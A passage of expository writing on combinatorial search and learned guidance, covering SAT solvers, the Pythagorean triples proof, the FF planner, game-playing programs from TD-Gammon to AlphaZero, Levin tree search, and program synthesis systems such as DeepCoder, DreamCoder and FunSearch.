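The learned clauses come from resolution, the proof method in Haken's theorem. Clauses 3 and 2 contain G with opposite signs, so they combine into ¬A ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬F. Resolving that with clause 1 removes F and leaves ¬A ∨ ¬E, which rules out all 64 assignments in which A and E are both true. The second learned clause rules out 128. In a formula with 100 variables, a learned clause with two literals would rule out 2^98 assignments.

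The backjump saves work because B, C and D played no part in either conflict. A solver that only backtracks would next change D, the last decision before E, and run into the same two conflicts. It would do this for all eight combinations of B, C and D, for a total of 16 conflicts instead of two.

Solvers also restart from time to time, cancelling all their current decisions to escape a series of unlucky early guesses but keeping the learned clauses. The solver Chaff (2001) made the whole process much faster by preferring to decide variables that had appeared in recent conflicts and by tracking only two literals in each clause. As long as neither of these literals is false, the clause can't force a value for any variable, so the solver can skip it.

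### Formulas from industry

An important early use was bounded model checking, which asks whether a chip or program can reach a faulty state within a certain number of steps. The formula describes the system's state at each step, much as Cook's construction describes a run of a computer. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues report in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023) that these formulas had tens of thousands of variables and clauses, and that CDCL solved them up to 100 times faster than any other approach. Solvers now handle some industrial formulas with millions of variables. Engineers use them to verify hardware and operating systems, and to work out which versions of software packages can be installed together.

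Better algorithms contributed more to this progress than faster computers did. Fichte and colleagues describe an experiment that showed this by running 20-year-old solvers on new hardware and modern solvers on 20-year-old hardware. Researchers disagree about how long the rapid progress lasted. Sakallah has argued that there has been no major breakthrough in close to two decades. In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) collected old solvers in a "SAT Museum" to show that solvers keep getting faster. Both could be right, since many small improvements can add up to a large one.

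### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no such triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

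Their formula has a variable for each number, and the variable is true if the number is red. Each triple adds two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue number. The researchers dropped any triple containing a number that appears in no other triple, because that number can always be coloured to give its triple both colours. Repeating this left 3,745 variables and about 10^1,127 possible colourings. Since swapping the two colours makes no difference, they also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that appears in the most triples.

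They then divided the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers. To choose a number to divide on, the program tried both colours for each candidate, followed the forced consequences, and measured how many clauses shrank to two literals. Short clauses soon force other values, so it picked a number for which both colours produced many important two-literal clauses. It divided each case again in the same way, giving billions of smaller cases in total. A CDCL solver worked through the smaller cases within each original case in order, keeping its learned clauses from one to the next.

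This method, called cube-and-conquer, uses each technique where it works best. Measuring consequences across the whole formula is good for dividing a hard problem, while CDCL is good for finishing a case that has a short proof. On five randomly chosen cases from the original million, the combination took 108 to 228 seconds per case, while CDCL alone took 150 to 1,373.

The full computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, or roughly two days on 800 processor cores. The researchers had estimated 300,000 processor-hours with the program's standard rule for dividing problems. They got the rest of the saving by adjusting the rule's numerical settings by hand for this problem.

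Anyone can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a second. Showing that no colouring exists up to 7,825 took a proof of almost 200 terabytes, including a proof that the million cases cover every possibility. A program checked the proof in about 16,000 processor-hours. The researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided the problem, from which others can regenerate the proof.

Heule and colleagues described proofs of this kind as giving no direct understanding, but they found a short explanation of why 7,825 is the limit. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives the same colours to 2,304 of them. Two of these, 5,180 and 5,865, are red and form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 would have to be blue. Two others, 625 and 7,800, are blue and also form a triple with 7,825, so it would have to be red. The explanation still depends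 on a large computation to show that those four numbers must have these colours, and the researchers did not know whether a human-readable proof exists.

### The FF planner ignores harmful effects

Bylander had proved planning PSPACE-complete, which made it seem an even less promising field. Yet at a planning competition in 2000, a program called FF (Fast-Forward) outperformed all other fully automatic planners. Its heuristic comes from an easier version of the task, in which operators can make conditions true but never false (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001, *The FF Planning System*).

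In Gripper, the task of moving balls between rooms, this means that the robot's arm is still free after it picks up a ball, and that the robot is still in the first room after it moves to the second. For four balls, the easier task takes nine steps: four to pick up the balls, one to change rooms and four to put them down. FF would therefore estimate nine steps, but the real task takes 11. The gap widens with more balls because the easier task never requires the robot to go back.

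Finding the shortest plan for the easier task is NP-hard, but finding a reasonable one takes only polynomial time. FF starts with the conditions that are true now, adds everything the available operators could make true, and repeats this until all the goals appear. It then works backwards, choosing an operator for each goal and treating that operator's preconditions as new goals. Because nothing becomes false in the easier task, the choices can't interfere with each other, so FF never has to undo one. FF uses the length of the resulting plan as its estimate.

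FF searches greedily. It looks one step ahead of the current state, then two, and so on, until it finds a state with a lower estimate, then moves there and never backtracks. It considers only "helpful" operators, which achieve something the easier plan needs straight away. In one factory-scheduling task, FF visited 637 states with 523,030 possible next states in total, only 7,663 of which came from helpful operators. Ignoring the other operators can cut off every solution, so if the greedy search fails, FF starts again with a slower search that considers them all.

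On Gripper, the number of states FF evaluates grows only in proportion to the size of the task. This is possible because FF does not have to prove that its plan is the shortest. Hoffmann and Nebel also attribute FF's performance to the test problems. Almost all the standard ones have some plan that is easy to find in principle, and in the delivery tasks FF rarely had to look more than two steps ahead to find a better state.

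FF did worse when ignoring harmful effects hid the main difficulty. In the Mystery delivery tasks, vehicles have limited fuel. Driving uses up fuel in the real task but not in the easier version, so FF could strand a vehicle it still needed. FF failed on four tasks that an earlier planner had solved.

### Random formulas and pigeonholes

Hoffmann and Nebel also built a set of planning tasks from random SAT formulas with 5 to 30 variables each. Each step of a plan sets one variable, and the goal is to make every clause true. FF solved the smallest tasks but only two of the larger ones. It estimated the number of remaining steps by counting the variables it still had to set, without accounting for possible conflicts between their values.

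The formulas came from the range of clauses per variable where random formulas are hardest to solve. To make a random formula, a program picks three variables for each clause and negates each with a probability of one half. A given assignment then satisfies each clause with a probability of 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has an average of 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions. This average falls below 1 at about 5.2 clauses per variable. The satisfiability threshold, where large formulas go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one, is lower, at about 4.27. The average stays above 1 between these two points because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull it up.

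Well below the threshold, a formula has so many solutions that most guesses are consistent with at least one. Well above it, a wrong guess usually leads to a conflict quickly. Near the threshold, a solver may have to set many variables before it discovers a mistake. A random formula with several hundred variables can therefore be too hard for a solver that handles industrial formulas with millions.

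Programs that repeatedly make small changes to an assignment can often solve larger random formulas, but they can't prove that a formula has no solution. CDCL also faces a theoretical barrier. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all random formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs when the number of clauses per variable is fixed at any value well above the threshold.

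Haken's theorem shows that pigeonhole formulas also require exponentially long resolution proofs, although they are highly regular. Reusing learned clauses can make CDCL's proofs exponentially shorter than those of a solver that only backtracks, but they are still resolution proofs, so the theorem applies to them. A person solves the problem by counting the pigeons and boxes. Some modern solvers do something similar by looking for groups of clauses that limit how many variables can be true, then reasoning about the totals. The proof format used for the Pythagorean triples is as powerful as extended resolution, so it can express short pigeonhole proofs if the solver finds them.

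### Structure in the problem and in the program

According to Fichte and colleagues, the standard explanation for the success of SAT solvers is that industrial formulas have "hidden structure", which solvers exploit without identifying it. A chip, for example, consists of parts with relatively few connections between them, so a conflict in one part may involve only a few variables. The contrast with random formulas supports this explanation, but the pigeonhole formulas show that the structure must be of a kind that the solver's rules can use.

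Researchers have not yet turned this into a full theory. They have found measures of structure that correlate with fast solving but don't guarantee it. They have also proved that certain algorithms are fast on formulas with particular structures, but most of those algorithms differ from CDCL. Because no one can yet predict which formulas CDCL will solve quickly, "structure" is partly a name for whatever makes a formula easy.

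People devised the programs' rules, often by studying particular problems. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledged designing FF's search and pruning methods by looking at standard test problems, which biased it towards similar tasks. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, note that FF and other leading planning heuristics each took years of theoretical work and hand-tuning. Symbolic geometry provers also depend on rules that people chose. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, argue that designing SAT solvers by hand now brings diminishing returns, so they had language models rewrite the solvers.

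## Learned judgement in game search and how much it saves, 1992–2026

A neural network can learn the kind of judgement that people built by hand into Deep Blue's scoring formula and FF's heuristic. Games are a good place to measure how much search this judgement saves, because researchers can remove either the network or the search from a program and see how much worse it plays.

### TD-Gammon

The deep look-ahead that worked in chess is impractical in backgammon, where players roll two dice before every move. There are 21 different rolls, each allowing about 20 legal moves, so a turn has about 420 possible outcomes, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Looking just three turns ahead would mean scoring about 74 million positions. Gerald Tesauro of IBM therefore designed TD-Gammon to rely mainly on judging positions well. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how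 the program's neural network learned to estimate the expected result of a position by playing against itself.

TD-Gammon scores every legal move with its neural network and plays the best one. Training moves the network's estimate for each position closer to its estimate one turn later, and the last estimate closer to the actual result. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and 70% a turn later. The first estimate was probably too low, so training raises it slightly. It also raises the estimates for earlier positions, by amounts that shrink by a constant factor for each turn further back. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned in a similar way, but only from features that Samuel had listed, whereas TD-Gammon's network has a layer of intermediate units that can learn new ones.

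The network started with random weights, and its early games lasted hundreds or thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces had reached a strong intermediate level. It matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on experts' games and given handcrafted features. Adding those features to the self-taught network made it much stronger than any previous program.

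TD-Gammon 1.0 lost to three leading players by 13 points over 51 games, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost to top players by 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. The later versions had more training and a two-turn search, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between a good move and a very good one. It still chose well because the positions it compared were similar, being only one move apart, so its errors on them were also similar and largely cancelled out. A value function used only to rank moves can therefore be much less accurate than one used to prove that a solution is the shortest.

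TD-Gammon's main weakness was in endgames, where a person could work out the best move exactly. Tesauro expected searching one turn further to remove many of these mistakes. He also expected chess and Go to be harder to learn through self-play, because without dice to force it into a wide variety of positions, a program may keep repeating a narrow range of bad games.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

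A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences. Positions are also difficult to score with a formula. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used two kinds of network. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Its value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself.

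AlphaGo combined them using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations over many rounds. For each move in the tree, the program stores the policy's probability P, the number of rounds N that have gone through the move, and the average result Q of those rounds, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

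Q + c × P × √(total rounds through the position) / (1 + N),

until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. Here is an example with three moves after 16 rounds, with c = 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
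| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The program selects C, which it has not tried before, and adds the resulting position to the tree. The policy network assigns a probability to each of the opponent's replies. AlphaGo evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game that a simpler policy plays to the end. If the estimate is 0 (even) and the quick game is a win (+1), the evaluation is 0.5. The program then updates N and Q for every move it followed in this round. Here that is only C, which now has an N of 1 and a Q of 0.5.

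C's total is now 0.71, so the next round follows C again and then one of the opponent's replies. If the position after that reply evaluates to −0.1, C's average falls to 0.2 and its total to 0.34, and the search returns to A, whose total is 0.36. If C's first evaluation had been −0.3, and the averages for A and B had stayed the same, the program would not have tried C again for roughly 90 rounds. When time runs out, the program plays the move it followed in the most rounds, because a high average may come from a few lucky evaluations.

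The search never permanently rules out a move with a nonzero probability, because the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that outputs move probabilities and a value. The search uses this value alone, without playing quick games. The network starts with random weights. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 rounds of search and chooses its move according to how many rounds each candidate move received.

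Training then adjusts the network to predict what the search preferred and who won. For each position it reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here v is the network's value, z is the game's result (+1 or −1), p is the network's probability for a move, π is the share of rounds the search gave that move, and the sum covers all the moves. If the network gave a move 10% but the search spent 60% of its rounds on it, training raises the 10% towards 60%. The next search starts from these better probabilities, so it finds still better moves for the network to learn from. AlphaZero later used the same loop for chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and AlphaProof used a similar one for mathematical proofs.

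After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and tested it with and without search. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
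| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors.

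This ablation understates the value of search because it removes search only from play. The network had been trained on 29 million games in which search chose every move. Search also made up for things the network was slow to learn. Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, which are forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. This may be because reading a ladder means following one line for many moves, which is easier step by step than by recognising a pattern.

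### A thousand times fewer positions

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading program that used alpha-beta search and a handwritten scoring formula. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. In another 1,200 games against Stockfish, which started from 12 common openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

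Examining 875 times as many positions lets a program look only a few moves further ahead. With 30 moves per position, plain minimax needs 900 times as many positions to look two moves further, while alpha-beta with perfect move ordering can look four moves further for the same increase. AlphaZero examined fewer positions, but its network more than made up for the difference by concentrating the search on promising lines.

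The match wasn't an even test of the two methods. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched. AlphaZero also needed a lot of computing beforehand. It overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but that training used 5,000 chips to generate games.

Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network in August 2020 but kept alpha-beta search. The network, NNUE, is small enough to run on ordinary processors. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. The network learned from millions of positions scored by a moderate-depth search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, it added about 90 Elo points in tests totalling 100,000 games.

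Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network halved Stockfish's speed, to just over 50 million positions per second. Even with perfect ordering, alpha-beta must examine about 5.5 times as many positions for each extra move of depth, so halving the speed reduced the search depth by less than one move. The Stockfish wiki later rated the handwritten formula about 250 Elo points below the network, and the developers removed it in August 2023. The strongest alpha-beta program had thus replaced human chess knowledge with learned judgement, but it still examined hundreds of times as many positions per second as AlphaZero.

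### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without looking beyond the next move. They had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second judging each legal move in each position from 10 million human games. This gave 15.3 billion judgements and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after a given move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

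The largest network, with 270 million weights, achieved a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2,299. The researchers suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. A tournament between programs gave these ratings:

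| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's judgements | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | not tested | 2,711 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's methods. Searching for 400 rounds per move raised both programs' ratings by 440 to 480 points. The transformer remained about 400 points behind the version of Stockfish it had learned from.

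Memorisation can't explain the transformer's play, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But its strength still came from searches Stockfish had run in advance. The program also needed Stockfish's help during play when it was winning easily, because many moves then had nearly the same estimate and it could switch between plans without ever finishing the game. If its five best moves all had estimates above 99% and Stockfish's analysis confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice.

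Networks also recognise some things that deep search misses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a network that correctly judged a fortress to be a draw. A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side can never break through. A search 30 moves deep may still end with the stronger side ahead in pieces, and so score the position as winning.

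### A limit on the work that a policy leaves

None of these experiments shows how the savings change as problems get longer. For puzzles and other problems without an opponent, *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound that depends on how good the policy is. The paper's method, Levin tree search, adapts an idea Leonid Levin published in 1973. It always expands the state with the lowest d/π, where d is the number of steps taken to reach the state and π is the product of the policy's probabilities for those steps.

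A program that always expands the most probable state can get stuck. Suppose a choice with a probability of ½ leads into an endless corridor with no further choices. Every state in the corridor keeps the probability ½, so the program would never try anything less likely. Counting the steps as well lowers the corridor's priority the further the program goes.

Levin tree search expands at most d/π states before it finds a solution, where d is the solution's depth and π is its probability. If c is this bound, every state expanded earlier has a d/π of at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. The expanded states form a tree, and the number of states on each branch is at most the depth of its end point, which is at most c times the end point's probability. The end points are alternatives to one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the whole tree has at most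 c states.

Suppose a puzzle has 10 choices at each step and a 40-step solution, and the policy gives each correct step a probability of 0.9. Then π is 0.9^40, or about 0.0148, and the search expands at most 40/0.0148, or about 2,700 states. Blind search might have to try all 10^40 sequences. For an 80-step solution, the bound for the guided search is about 366,000 states.

| Probability of each correct step | 40 steps | 80 steps | 160 steps |
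|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4×10^13 | 9.7×10^25 | 2.3×10^50 |
| 0.9 | 2,700 | 366,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 0.99 | 60 | 179 | 799 |

Guidance therefore reduces the base of the exponential, but the work still grows exponentially. Each extra step multiplies it by about 1.11 (1/0.9) instead of 10, and a long enough problem is still out of reach. The growth stops being exponential only if the policy makes fewer mistakes per step on longer problems. If the policy gives the correct step a probability of 97.5% on a 40-step problem and 98.75% on an 80-step problem, the bound only doubles, from 110 to 219. Pohl and Gaschnig had found a similar condition for heuristics, whose errors must not grow in proportion to the length of the solution.

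One bad guess can also make the search much longer. If the policy gives 39 of the 40 steps a probability of 0.9 but the other only 0.001, the bound rises from 2,700 to 2.4 million. If it gives that step a probability of zero, the search may never find the solution. Mixing in a small amount of random choice is a simple way to guard against this, because every step then keeps some probability.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 small levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They compared it with LAMA, a symbolic planner that uses FF's heuristic.

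| Method | Levels solved | States expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Search with equal probabilities for all moves | 88 | 94.4 million |
| Network alone, one attempt per level | 669 | 0.09 million |
| Search guided by the network | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

The search and the network each did much worse alone, although the search without the network was limited to 100,000 states per level. The network had learned only from levels it could solve in a single attempt, roughly the easiest 65%, and search compensated for its poor guidance on the rest. Two levels accounted for more than half of the 6.6 million states expanded. On the other 998, guided search expanded slightly fewer states than LAMA. Making 1% of the policy random cut the total to 5.0 million by helping on the hardest levels. Levin tree search also found shorter solutions than LAMA, averaging 40 moves against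 52. But LAMA needed no training, while the network trained for 3.5 billion steps.

### Restarting the search from promising states

A program that could recognise the halfway point of the 80-step problem could solve two 40-step problems instead, using about 5,400 expansions in total rather than 366,000. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis turned this idea into a general method in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024).

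Their program behaves as if it started a new Levin tree search from every state it visits. A function called a rerooter gives each state a weight, and the program divides its effort between the searches in proportion to these weights. A high weight might go to a state where the program has solved part of a puzzle or proved a lemma that looks useful. If ordinary Levin tree search takes T steps, the new method takes about q × T^(1/q) steps in the best case, where q is the number of useful restarting points. For example, if T is 10^12 and q is 4, it takes about 4,000 steps, ignoring a constant factor.

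False clues reduce the saving. Suppose the program gives equal weight to the starting state and ten clues in the 80-step problem, and only one clue is the halfway point. The program then splits its effort 11 ways, and the bound is about 30,000. If about 135 searches shared the effort, the gain would disappear. Orseau and colleagues proved that this loss is mostly unavoidable. In a standard set of problems with misleading clues, no algorithm can improve on their method by more than about a factor of four.

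With reliable clues at regular intervals, search time would grow exponentially only with the distance between clues, rather than the length of the whole solution. The difficulty is then recognising good intermediate states. The researchers expected that a network could learn to do this, but left it to future work.

### Language models as policies

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so it can serve as a policy for steps of reasoning. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, used these probabilities to guide Levin tree search without having the model evaluate each partial solution. At each state, the program samples up to three next steps from the model. The d/π bound still holds, but only for the tree of sampled steps, so the search can't find a solution that includes an unsampled step.

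They compared this with depth-first search, which follows the most promising step as far as it goes before trying another. If the model is 51% in favour of one step and 49% in favour of another, depth-first search explores everything after the first before it looks at the second. Levin tree search switches to the second once the first has become too expensive. These are the results for rearranging blocks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

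| Steps in the plan | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 6.5% | 0.0% |

On a set of logic problems, the same model scored 70.4% with Levin tree search and 49.0% with depth-first search. Pendurkar and Sharon deliberately used small models and computing budgets, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. Accuracy fell with longer plans, as one would expect when each step has a substantial chance of being wrong.

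Another part of the problem was that the search stopped at the first complete answer, correct or not. The bound limits the work needed to reach an answer but does not guarantee that it is correct. The researchers used a checker only to score the results.

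## Learned models that search for programs, 2017–2026

The steps of a search can also be the instructions of a computer program. Program synthesis is the task of finding a program that matches a description of what it should do, often a few example inputs with their correct outputs.

### Counting the programs in a small language

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) introduced a small language for processing lists of numbers. Ten of its functions, such as SORT, REVERSE and SUM, work on their own, and another five each need one of 19 small operations. For example, MAP can multiply every number in a list by 4, and FILTER can keep only the numbers below zero. The ten functions and the permitted pairings make 38 possible instructions, so there are 38^n sequences of n instructions, or 54,872 of length 3 and about 79 million of length 5. Choosing which input or earlier result each instruction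 works on raises the totals to about 2 million and 10 billion.

Here is a four-instruction program in this language, applied to the list −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11:

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| FILTER (below 0) | −17, −3, −5, −9, −8 |
| MAP (times 4) | −68, −12, −20, −36, −32 |
| SORT | −68, −36, −32, −20, −12 |
| REVERSE | −12, −20, −32, −36, −68 |

A synthesis program is given only the first list and the last, and has to find the instructions that turn one into the other. It can test a candidate by running it on the first list, but a candidate that produces the last list may still be wrong. For example, doubling and squaring both turn 2 into 4. More examples reduce this ambiguity, and many synthesis programs also choose the shortest program that fits.

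### DeepCoder predicts which functions a program needs

The numbers in the output above are all negative multiples of 4 in decreasing order, which gives clues about the program that produced them. DeepCoder (2017) trains a neural network to pick up such clues. The network reads five input-output examples and estimates the probability that each of the language's 34 components (15 functions and 19 operations) appears in the program. Training data is plentiful because a computer can generate millions of programs and run them to produce examples.

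A symbolic search then uses these probabilities. The method that worked best with them first tries only the most probable components, then starts again with a larger set if it fails. Balog and colleagues assume that the work grows as C^T, where C is the number of components allowed and T is the program's length. For a five-step program, that is about 45 million units of work with all 34 components, but 100,000 with ten. But if the network ranks a necessary component last and the search adds components one at a time, the repeated searches take about six times as much work as a single search with all 34.

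Balog and colleagues tested several search methods on 500 three-step programs, with and without the network. The searches without it ordered the components by how common they were in general. These are the time limits each method needed to solve 40% of the tasks:

| Search method | Without network | With network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 126 ms | 33 ms | 3.9 |
| Gradually enlarging the set | 335 ms | 6.1 ms | 55 |
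| λ², an existing synthesis tool | 49.6 s | 0.52 s | 95 |

The network helped less on harder tasks. The speed-ups for solving 60% of the tasks were 2.9, 31.5 and 6.2 times. A network trained on four-step programs also significantly sped up the search for five-step ones.

Search also contributed a great deal. When Balog and colleagues trained a network to write the whole program itself, it could compete with the other methods only on programs of one or two steps. DeepCoder's problems were very simple. Its language has no general loops, and its programs match only the easiest problems on programming-competition websites. The examples also used numbers as large as 256, which reveal more about a program than small numbers do.

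### DreamCoder extends its own language

DeepCoder's designers chose a language that suited their problems. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that starts with a basic language and adds functions to it as it repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the "wake" phase, DreamCoder tries to solve a set of tasks. A neural network reads each task's examples and estimates which functions a solution is likely to use. A symbolic search then generates programs in order from most to least probable and runs each one on the examples.

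In its "abstraction" phase, DreamCoder looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions and turns them into new functions. It chooses the functions that minimise the combined length of its library and all the solutions rewritten to use it. Suppose two solutions of 12 symbols each, 24 in total, share a piece of 9 symbols. Storing the piece once takes 9 symbols, and each solution shrinks to 3 symbols plus a one-symbol name for the new function, so the total falls to 17. If only one solution contained the piece, storing it would raise the total to 25, so DreamCoder would leave it where it is.

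Recurring pieces are often hard to spot because they look different in different solutions. DreamCoder therefore considers many equivalent ways of writing each solution, which creates another combinatorial explosion. In one example, two short programs had about 10^14 rewritings, which would have taken centuries to list. DreamCoder stores each shared part only once, so it could represent all the rewritings in a structure with a million nodes, built in minutes. The useful piece it found was MAP, one of the functions that DeepCoder's designers had supplied by hand.

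The "dreaming" phase trains the network. A typical run has only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train it well, so half of the training examples are imaginary. DreamCoder combines library functions at random, runs the resulting program, and treats its behaviour as a new task. It then searches for the most probable solution to this task and trains the network to predict it. A better library produces more realistic imaginary tasks, which make the network better at solving the real ones.

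### How a richer language shortens the search

DreamCoder learned to sort lists in stages. It first created a function that filters a list, then used it to write one that finds the largest number, and used that to write one that finds the nth largest. It then found a sorting program in under ten minutes. The program uses five function calls to find the largest number, the second largest and so on. It would take 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for that version would take more than 10^72 years.

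A larger library gives the search more choices at each step, but it can reduce the number of steps. Suppose the original language has 15 functions and DreamCoder adds 20:

| Language | Functions | Calls in the solution | Programs of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 32 | 15^32, or about 4×10^37 |
| Extended | 35 | 5 | 35^5, or about 53 million |

The extra functions don't help on a task that can't use them. If a solution takes five calls in either language, going from 15 functions to 35 raises the number of candidates from about 760,000 to 53 million. With these figures, the larger language reduces the search only if it makes the solution at least 24% shorter, because 35 is about 15^1.31. The neural network reduces the extra searching by directing the search to a few likely functions.

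Experiments support this division of labour. On 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. With an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best program in a 2017 competition. That program had a separate hand-designed library for each problem, while DreamCoder used one that it had learned. DreamCoder also solved nearly all the test problems that involved drawing pictures or building block towers, while versions without the network or without a growing library solved at most 60%.

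DreamCoder usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors to learn the library and the network for one type of task. It also needs tasks of varying difficulty, because it can extract useful pieces only from tasks it has already solved. If every task needed a 32-call program, it would solve none and have no pieces to extract.

### FunSearch and the cap-set problem

A language model has already learned from a large amount of human code, so it can propose programs in an ordinary programming language without building up to them gradually as DreamCoder does. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that combines such a model with an evaluator, a symbolic program that runs each proposal and scores the result.

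Romera-Paredes and colleagues' main test was the cap-set problem. In n dimensions, a vector is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three add up to zero in every position, where totals of 3 and 6 also count as zero. The largest cap set in two dimensions has four vectors, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the maximum only up to six dimensions. For eight dimensions, the team estimated that there are around 3^1,600 possible sets, or about 10^763.

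FunSearch searches for a program that builds a large cap set, rather than for the set itself. The researchers wrote most of this program, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the vector with the highest priority, skipping any vector that would stop the set from being a cap set. FunSearch supplies only the function that calculates the priorities. The initial function gives every vector the same priority. If the program then breaks ties in numerical order, it collects exactly the vectors that contain no 2, of which there are 2^8, or 256, in eight dimensions.

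In each round, FunSearch takes two functions from a database, usually ones that scored well, and puts them in a prompt with the worse one first. The language model then writes a third. The evaluator runs the new function and scores it by the number of vectors in the resulting cap set. It rejects functions that fail, take too long or produce an invalid set, and stores the others in the database with their scores. To keep the functions varied, FunSearch divides them into separate groups. Periodically, it clears the worse half of the groups and restarts them with copies of good functions from the rest.

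After about a million proposals, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Any two vectors have exactly one third vector that would bring their sum to zero, so the evaluator can check the set with only 130,816 lookups, one per pair. This check confirms that the set is valid, but not that it is the largest possible.

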